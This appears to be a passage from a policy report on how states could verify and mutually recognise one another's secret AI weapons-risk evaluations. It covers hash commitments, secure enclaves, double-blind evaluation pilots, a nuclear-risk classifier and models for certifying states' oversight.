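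The method depends on the reference warhead because it works by showing that other objects are the same as one the inspector already trusts. State B has no such reference for AI, because there is no classified AI test for weapons risks that it already knows to be good.

### Fixing the test before the result

Showing that two things are identical is much easier with computer files. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code.

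Before testing the model, state A could put its tasks, answer key and marking rules in a file, hash the file, and send the resulting code to state B. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If state A disliked the score and rewrote some of the questions, the new file would no longer match the code. State A should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can use the code to confirm a guess about the contents.

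State B can't judge the test's quality from the code alone, since state A could have hashed a blank page. But suppose a cleared specialist from an ally reads the tasks in state A, judges them sound and tells state B which code belongs to them. The approved test would then play the same role as the reference warhead, and state B could recognise it in every later run without seeing it.

A commitment also doesn't show how many tests state A ran. State A could commit to ten tests and disclose only the most reassuring result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best scorer. State B would therefore need a record of every commitment and every run, including those that state A abandoned.

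An evaluator could also hash each correct answer separately and give the developer the hashes. The developer could then mark its own model's answers by hashing them and checking for matches, without seeing the answer key. This works only if each correct answer has one exact form and is hard to guess. With a multiple-choice question, anyone can hash all four options and see which one matches. Hashing fails for written explanations because two correct ones rarely use the same words. For weapons questions it could also be dangerous, since an attacker could use the hashes to confirm that an answer was right.

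Zero-knowledge proofs could let state B check a test score without seeing the model or the test, and without trusting state A's computers. Software would turn the model's calculations into equations and produce a proof that a particular model, taking a particular test, got the stated score. But whoever produces the proof needs both the model and the test, so this method would not hide the evaluator's questions from the developer or the developer's model from the evaluator.

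It would also be slow for a large model, which performs an enormous number of calculations for each answer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) name zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves as tools that could give evaluators deeper access. They expect both will need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

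### A private test on a private model

A secure enclave, the most practical of these methods today, is isolated computing hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a key that exists only for that session. It also hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, which is called attestation. An outsider who has built the same software from public source code can compare the hashes before sending any data.

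The outsider no longer has to trust the operator alone, but does have to believe that the operator and the chip manufacturer are not working together. If state A is the United States, the operator might be a government laboratory using chips from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, all American companies. A German regulator might accept that, but a Chinese one probably would not, and an American regulator would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip. This is the same problem as with the information barrier, and replacing the electronics with bubble detectors cannot solve it here, because a language model needs a chip to run.

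State A also has to worry about leaks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that earlier secure hardware was vulnerable to attacks, including ones that deliberately cause faults or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They warn that the timing of communication between chips in large groups could reveal information about a model.

A developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide the code that prompts it. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, is designed to let each side share its code with some parts blanked out. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

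### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. They used the small 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96 percent of the time agreeing on what to run, and real secrets would probably have made them slower.

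The first run with real secrets came in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its smaller commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. There were two tests:

- AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Their subjects included chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards.
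- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. The Singapore test is the most relevant because a foreign government's evaluator used secret questions on an American company's secret model, without either side handing over its questions or model.

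The pilot was far from a classified weapons test. The MLCommons prompts tested whether a model gives harmful responses, not how much it could help someone build a weapon. MLCommons cautions that a model can do well on its benchmark without being safe. Trask and colleagues did not publish the scores, the running time or the cost. They cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent from using an enclave, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot.

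Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 13 of those processors just to hold its parameters. Trask and colleagues say the largest models will need secure clusters, which the team has not yet tried.

They also admit three weaknesses in the protection:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not have all the code inspected. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
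- Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the operating system from its source code, because Google builds it with private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the computers and supplied much of the proof that it had not seen the questions. There is no sign that it looked at them, and AVERI was free to refuse the arrangement. But if state A's government did all three, state B would have little reason to be reassured.

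An independent security firm could check part of such a system. NCC Group (2025) examined Google's Private AI Compute, a separate service for processing users' private data, and reviewed some of its source code and the log used to verify its software. State B could choose its own firm to do the same for state A's enclave.

The American centre has also taken an interest in this software, and signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST announced the agreement's aims but no results. It listed national security among the reasons a model or test might have to stay confidential, but the only uses it named were measuring effects on workers and productivity.

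### Turning classified knowledge into something shareable

A government can sometimes share proxy tasks in place of its secret material, or rewrite the knowledge behind the test so that people without a clearance can use it.

Anthropic worked with the NNSA, the American nuclear security agency, to test Claude. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model. They then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.

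Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA couldn't share its classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

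The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so its only mistakes were missed harmful prompts. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, if one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, that error rate would make about 99 of every 100 flags false.

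Anthropic found false alarms once it ran the classifier on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the events. A second system, which looked at several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know that it was running.

Outsiders can check whether the published percentages are consistent with each other, but little else. They cannot repeat the test without the list or the prompts, and Anthropic did not publish an error rate for real conversations. The NNSA both supplied the knowledge and confirmed the labels, so the account describes no independent check on either.

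State A could use the same approach for an AI test. Its cleared specialists could write an unclassified marking guide, and scientists in state B could apply the guide to their own tests. Unlike a score from a sealed computer, the guide would be something state B could use by itself. However, state B could not tell what the specialists had left out or how much it mattered. State A would also need to approve the guide for release to a foreign government, and permission to share something with a domestic company would not be enough.

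### One run for states A and B

Suppose that the evaluator in state A has 100 secret biology tasks and state B wants proof of the result. With an enclave, the run could go like this:

1. The evaluator settles its tasks, answer key, marking rules, prompts and number of attempts. It hashes them and sends state B the code.
2. The developer hashes the model's weights and sends state B that code as well.
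3. The evaluator, the developer and state B agree on the software for the run. State B builds it from public source code and notes the hash that it should produce.
4. State A starts the enclave and state B sends it a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the hash of the software. The number shows that the report is new and not a copy from an earlier run.
5. If the hash is right, the evaluator uploads the test and the developer uploads the model, both encrypted. The software checks each against the code that state B already holds.
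6. The model takes the test and the software marks it. State B receives a signed score with the number of attempts, refusals and software errors.
7. The enclave deletes the model. The evaluator keeps the encrypted transcripts and state B keeps their hash, so nobody can alter them unnoticed before an audit.

If human specialists had to mark the answers, they would need to read them outside the enclave, as AVERI's staff did in the pilot. State B would then have a proven set of answers but no proof that they were marked correctly.

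A classified test would be harder to arrange. The enclave would have to be in a building approved for the classified material, because encrypting the material doesn't change who may hold it. An official would probably have to approve each figure before it was released. State A would also possess the machine and have time and equipment to attack it.

Suppose that the model gets 12 of the 100 tasks right. The table shows what state B would know.

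| Question | Does the run answer it? | Who could answer the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Did this test run on this model? | Yes, if state B trusts the chip and the software | An independent security firm |
| Was the score really 12? | Yes, under the agreed marking rules | Nobody else needed if software did the marking |
| Is this the model on sale? | Not by itself | The developer, with attestation for its commercial service |
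| Do the tasks measure danger? | No | Specialists allowed to read them |
| Is the answer key right? | No | Specialists allowed to read it |
| Did the staff try hard enough? | Only partly, from the number of attempts | A second team with its own prompts |
| Would the model give meaningful help? | No | Experts who know the threat and the test |

The gap between the tested model and the commercial service may be the easiest of these to close. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets anyone verify which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. If a developer ran its public service this way, state B could compare the model on sale with the one that was tested.

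The enclave does not improve a poor test. If the 100 tasks were irrelevant to making a weapon, state B could verify the score, but the score would be meaningless. State B may learn little about other situations even from a good test. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much beyond the setting of the test.

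### Who could vouch for the questions

State B could also test for itself how well state A had elicited the model's abilities. In the 2024 pilot, each side gave the other a fake version of its data to practise on. State A could likewise provide invented tasks in the same format as the real ones. State B's staff would use them to develop their own way of prompting the model, then submit it to run on the real tasks inside the enclave. If state A's prompts produced a score of 12 and state B's produced 40, state A had not tried hard enough. State B would learn this without reading the real questions, though both sides would have to make sure that state B's code could not leak them.

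Someone has to read the tasks and the answer key to check them. If they are hazardous but unclassified, state B could ask for a random sample, much as the warhead inspector chooses detectors at random. State A would have committed to all 100 tasks beforehand, so it could not improve the sample after hearing which tasks state B had picked. If 20 of the tasks were badly flawed, a sample of 15 would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of five would have about a 68 percent chance. A specialist from state B could read the sample on site, with an export licence if necessary, and state A could replace those tasks afterwards.

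This wouldn't work for classified tasks, which state B's specialist isn't allowed to read. State A's own accreditation assessor could read them and sign their hash, but state B might not trust an assessor from the country under review. State B would be more likely to trust a specialist from an ally of both states, who would need to visit only when the test changed.

Private auditors could do the same for unclassified work, and AVERI already has some experience of it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AAL-4, the highest of Brundage's audit levels, as "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support agreements between countries. An enclave could supply part of the evidence for such an audit, but the auditors would still need people who understood the weapons.

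The United States and China share no obvious ally that could read either country's nuclear test questions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that collaborating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests could expose sensitive information, but they consider verification methods a suitable subject for cooperation between rivals. The two governments could therefore develop and inspect the enclave software together without discussing weapons. Each would have to check for flaws the other had planted in the software, and would still have to decide whether to trust that the other's test questions were good.

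## Should recognition be limited to non-sensitive domains?

State B can check some parts of a secret weapons-related test but has to take the rest on trust. If governments set up a mutual recognition arrangement for AI testing, they will need a rule for such tests. They could:

- exclude biological, chemical and nuclear tests from the arrangement
- recognise those tests only within small groups of allies
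- recognise an evaluator's unclassified methods, staff competence and quality system, but not the classified content of its tests
- recognise the system through which a state oversees its evaluators, instead of each evaluator
- recognise nothing and let each state run its own tests

### Leaving the weapons tests out

Governments could probably agree fastest on excluding sensitive domains, because none of them would have to change its secrecy laws. Lawmakers already make similar exceptions. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable exceptions across the countries it studied.

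Excluding AI tests for weapons risks from the arrangement would also prevent people from mistaking an internationally recognised mark for proof that foreign peers had checked those tests. At present, state A's AI evaluator could carry the mark even if foreign peers had visited only a food laboratory.

However, state B's regulator would still have to decide whether to allow the model. It might have internationally checked evidence that the model treats job applicants fairly, but only an unchecked letter about whether the model helps people make weapons. The tests where a mistake could do the most harm would get no outside scrutiny. A state with no testers of its own would probably accept the letter anyway, so excluding sensitive domains would not prevent states from relying on unchecked results.

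Another reason the legal exceptions are a poor precedent is that they cover systems built for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The AI models discussed here are commercial products, and only some of the testing is secret.

A rule based on subject would also exclude both too much and too little. It would exclude the published WMDP chemistry questions, which anyone can read, and the many biological tests that need no clearance. But it would include American cyber tests, which now have a classified process, because cyber is not one of the three domains.

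Members could exclude classified tests instead of whole domains, but a host that disliked foreign scrutiny could then avoid it by classifying more tests, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Governments often regulate AI for defence and national security through unpublished rules, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. If state B found no rules for state A's classified tests, the rules might be secret or might not exist, so it could not tell whether state A supervised those tests strictly or not at all.

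Supporters of exclusion can reply that it could be temporary. Members could begin with ordinary tests and add biology once there was a proficiency test for evaluators, while allies kept exchanging warnings in private. This is a good argument for waiting on nuclear weapon design, where most members could not judge the evidence even if they saw it. The argument is much weaker for biology, because scientists from many countries could start examining unclassified tests now.

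### Recognition among allies

A small group of allies could recognise more than a worldwide arrangement could. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect aligned states to share more information and to trust one another's judgement when they cannot share it. They also expect a small group to set up its rules faster. Governments in allied schemes for IT security and encryption do examine one another's work, which supports the first point.

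A club would disadvantage everyone outside it. Trager and colleagues warn that it would have less legitimacy with other states, which might then ignore its standards. A developer from outside the club could have an excellent test report from its own government that no member would accept.

Trade law might give that developer's government grounds to complain. Trager and colleagues explain that world trade agreements let a state restrict trade to protect life or health, provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguised trade barrier. The agreements also contain broad exceptions for essential security interests. State B would have a reasonable defence if it rejected an outsider's report because it could not examine the test, but the defence would be weaker if it had accepted an ally's report without examining that test either.

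The group could reduce the unfairness by letting any developer submit a model to a member's evaluator. That would work for a Brazilian or Indian company that trusted the member. But a Chinese company would probably refuse, because it would have to give an American or British government laboratory a version of its model without safeguards.

Alliance membership also helps less with AI testing for nuclear risks than for biological or chemical risks, because members' experts still could not read American Restricted Data without a separate agreement.

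### Recognising methods without the secret content

An evaluator's competence depends partly on things that are not secret, such as staff training, record-keeping and how it handles software faults. A foreign assessor could examine these for biological, chemical and nuclear testing, while someone with a clearance examines the classified tasks and answers.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI products. A developer would get one certificate for its management system, under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, and another for the product. State B could likewise recognise that state A's evaluator is well run and decide separately whether to believe its verdict on a particular model.

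Recognition suits biology best, because so much of the testing needs no clearance. In a test of nuclear weapon design, a foreign assessor would see orderly records, but the questions might be useless without the assessor knowing it.

The two parts are also hard to separate. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. State B might therefore be unable to interpret a score even if the evaluator is well run.

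A certificate that states what assessors did and did not examine would prevent some misunderstandings and help regulators see what to ask about next. It might read: "Foreign assessors have examined this evaluator's record-keeping, elicitation methods and automated grading. They have not examined its nuclear tasks or answer keys."

The certificate should also expire when the work changes. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An AI evaluator's certificate could lapse if the evaluator's lead biologist left or the evaluator replaced more than half of its tasks.

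State A would still decide which records were classified, and could use this power to hide poor work. Members could limit this abuse by agreeing beforehand on records that every host must show, such as hours spent on elicitation and the number of failed runs. If state A then withheld one, state B would at least know it was missing.

### Certifying states instead of evaluators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or AI projects. It would work in four steps:

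1. States agree on minimum standards for developing and releasing advanced AI.
2. Each state puts the standards into law and has a national regulator license and monitor its own companies.
3. The international organisation checks whether the state has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

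Certification could require a state to adopt the trade restrictions. Countries normally need political will to punish a rule-breaker, but under this version they would need it to prevent the punishment, which would follow by default.

Trager and colleagues propose leaving contact with companies to national regulators, because international inspectors would probably spread technical secrets if they examined the leading developers. They describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between the companies and the international body. They were mainly worried about secrets that help people build powerful AI, but the same design could protect weapons information. A state's own cleared staff would enter the classified laboratory, and foreign reviewers would examine how the state supervised it.

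*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. A commercial model that undergoes a classified test does not fit neatly into either category, because the model is civilian but much of the evidence about its danger belongs to national security agencies outside the proposal's scope.

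### How aviation and finance review states

The proposal borrows from organisations that already review governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places these reviews between states' reports on their own compliance and the more intrusive inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises aviation safety. It looks at eight "critical elements" of the state's oversight system. By January 2025, it had covered 187 member states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic. ICAO also monitors states between audits and checks whether they have fixed the problems it found, according to its *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*.

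The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves enforcement to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments of whether other countries can supervise their airlines to ICAO standards. It does not assess the airlines themselves, but it can bar them if their country falls short. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. The United States and China can therefore use the same international standards without relying on each other's goodwill.

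A state can also act before any audit is complete. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in Sinai. State B would need the same freedom to suspend recognition of state A's tests.

In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses how well countries fight money laundering. It checks them against 40 recommendations and separately judges whether their systems achieve 11 outcomes, so a country with good laws can still do badly if it does not use them. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list.

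The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, which shows that reviews backed by economic pressure can change laws. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so it is difficult to tell how much crime the reviews prevented. AI regulators would have the same difficulty measuring what their reviews prevent.

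The aviation figures are also inconclusive. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew enormously. But ICAO has audited states for only about 25 years, and better aircraft must explain much of the improvement.

Canada's experience shows that a review of a regulatory system can miss how safe the industry is in practice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave Canada 64 out of 100 for carrying out international safety standards, down from 95 in 2005, according to AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*. Canadian airlines and the transport department replied that the audit had measured regulatory oversight, and that Canadian flying was still among the safest in the world.

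If they were right, a country can have safe aircraft despite weak oversight. The reverse could happen in AI. State A might have strong laws and an independent regulator, but use a test for nuclear risks that measures the wrong things.

### What reviewers could see from outside the laboratory

State B would learn very little from a review limited to state A's published laws. In its *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor's Checklist* (2025), the FAA asks a foreign state for evidence of licensing and certification work that the state has completed. Reviewers of AI oversight could ask for similar evidence, much of which would contain no weapons information.

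| Question for state A | Evidence that reviewers could examine |
|---|---|
| Can the regulator demand a test or delay a release? | The law, and cases in which the regulator used it |
| Do qualified people check the classified work? | The number of cleared assessors, their fields and the dates of their visits |
| Do they find mistakes? | Counts of faults by type, with the date on which the evaluator fixed each one |
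| Can officials change a verdict? | A dated log of every verdict and any later change, with technical details removed |
| Does a warning have consequences? | The number of warnings, and what the developer or regulator did next |
| Can the evaluator do the basic work? | Its grades in harmless proficiency tests |

State B could learn more from some of these records than from a tour of the building. If the records showed that state A's assessors had visited 12 times in three years, found 30 faults and confirmed that the evaluator had fixed 28, state B could have some confidence that the assessors were looking for faults. If the records showed 12 visits and no faults, the assessors might have been careless or afraid to report a problem.

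Reviewers should also interview some of the cleared assessors. Without discussing a weapon, an assessor could explain how they chose which tasks to read and say whether anyone had pressed them to approve a test. State A would probably want a security officer in the room, which might make the assessor less candid.

If the rules for classified testing were secret, state A could brief one or two senior reviewers on them in private. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled national intelligence similarly after the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. It limited access to a few staff, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and let governments brief its director general privately. Trager and colleagues think such procedures would ease the problem for AI but not solve it, because leading states would still withhold some information.

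Desk research cannot replace a review. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to rate countries' capacity for cross-border work on AI. One indicator is whether the national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement. This is useful background, but a country could meet the indicator without having an AI evaluator.

### States without cleared experts

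Most relying states have no one who can judge a classified test of AI weapons risks. Excluding sensitive domains from recognition would hurt these states most, because they could not replace the missing evidence and many would not qualify for an allied group.

Trager and colleagues suggest that their international organisation could monitor companies on behalf of any state that asked. The state would keep the power to punish violations, but would not have to build a technical agency. Outside monitoring might also be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared the agency to a company inspecting a lift, and doubted that people would have the same faith in a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift.

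After the International Civil Aviation Organization audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. Small states could get similar training in reading AI test reports and spotting weak elicitation.

Ten countries might also jointly employ a few virologists and chemists to examine unclassified tests on their behalf. This would not work for nuclear weapon design, because the countries that employ weapon designers would not lend them out to discuss it. A small state could instead ask for separate verdicts from two nuclear-armed governments with different commercial interests. This would not help it understand either test, but neither government could mislead it alone.

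### Testing everything again

If every state ran its own tests, none would have to show its secret tasks to anyone or trust another state's conclusions. Repeating tests can also improve the science. Thurnherr warns that if AI institutes avoid all duplication, they may all rely on the same flawed methods.

Repeated testing could place a heavy burden on developers. If 20 states each tested a model in three domains, the developer would have to support 60 tests, compared with six if two evaluators tested it in each domain and everyone else accepted their results. Thurnherr argues that conflicting national demands could use up resources that companies would otherwise spend on safety measures. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that certification gives firms easier access to foreign markets and cuts repeated compliance costs. Neither work measures the cost of repeated weapons-risk tests, but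 a developer that faced 60 of them would have good reason not to release its model in some smaller countries.

Leaks are a more serious concern, because the chance of one rises with the number of people and institutions that hold sensitive information. This is one of Thurnherr's reasons for limiting what institutes share. Suppose each testing team has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking something dangerous, independently of the others. The annual chance of at least one leak is then about 5 percent with five teams and about 18 percent with 20.

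The real figures are unknown, and a leaked biology question would do less harm than a stolen model without safeguards. But if each state retested the model, it would write its own hazardous questions, collect its own dangerous answers and probably want access to a version that did not refuse to answer. Foreign assessors who read one set of tasks on site, without taking copies, would create fewer opportunities for a leak.

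Another drawback of nuclear retesting is that a country without nuclear weapons would have to assemble people who understand weapon design to test a model properly. Its neighbours might reasonably wonder what else those people would do.

Supporters could limit retesting to a few capable states. The other states would then rely on those states' results and need some way to decide whether to trust them.

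### Allies, partners and rivals

The best arrangement for states A and B also depends on their relationship. If they are the United States and Britain, excluding tests for weapons risks would discard existing cooperation, since their institutes have tested the same models in biology. They could recognise each other's work in biology and much of chemistry, with cleared specialists reading classified tasks where both governments approved. For nuclear risk, each government could run its own test and compare verdicts with the other.

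Now suppose that state B is a friendly country whose agreement with state A protects ordinary classified information but doesn't cover nuclear weapons data. Its specialists might get permission to read a classified biology test but not a test of nuclear weapon design. For the nuclear test, state B would have to rely on a review of state A's oversight and perhaps on another nuclear power's verdict. A single rule for all three domains, if strict enough for nuclear secrets, would keep state B from seeing biology tests that state A was willing to show it.

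If the two countries are rivals, such as the United States and China, neither will show the other a classified test. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of rivals cooperating on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to cause harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

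They consider verification methods and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluations. A protocol mostly consists of what both sides already know, so agreeing on one need not reveal a secret. The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on which records an evaluator should keep. Each might still try to shape the standard to suit its own companies.

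Even in harmless subjects, the two sides would struggle to agree on how much to disclose about elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues note that techniques for drawing out a model's full ability can also improve its performance in ordinary use. Sharing the details may therefore help a rival build better AI, so the two sides could start by sharing only the number of attempts made and hours spent.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Software that detects altered test records might also benefit both sides and be simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information.

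American and Chinese talks on AI also began with general commitments. The two presidents discussed AI at their 2023 summit, and officials held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is valuable, but it did not require either country to give outsiders access to its laboratories.

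Retesting might be more practical for the United States and China than for many friendly states, because both have nuclear weapons and large scientific workforces. However, they would have unequal access to each other's models. American officials can download and test a Chinese model without permission if its weights are public, but Chinese officials would need an American company's cooperation, and possibly an export licence, to study a closed model without its safeguards.

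### Results by domain

The table shows what each approach would give state B if it were a friendly state without nuclear weapons.

| Approach | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the domain | Loses many checks that it could lawfully make | Loses checks on open chemistry | Loses little direct access, but has no agreed substitute |
| Recognise allies only | Good access if it belongs to the group | Good access, though military data may need licences | Verdicts only, unless a nuclear agreement covers the test |
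| Recognise methods but not classified content | Covers most of the work | Covers open chemistry, but less of any test that uses military knowledge | Covers records and staff, but not whether the questions are good |
| Recognise the oversight system | A useful addition to direct checks | Can show whether anyone tested chemistry separately | Probably the best evidence available, but still indirect |
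| Retest everything | Feasible with skilled biologists, at some risk of leaks | Feasible with specialist chemists | Not realistic for weapon design |

No approach gives the same result in all three columns. State B could use different approaches for different domains, and even within a single test. For a biology test, it could recognise the evaluator's methods, send a virologist to read a sample of the tasks and, if a few tasks stayed classified, ask for a review of state A's oversight. A rule based on the kind of information, instead of the kind of weapon, would allow this.
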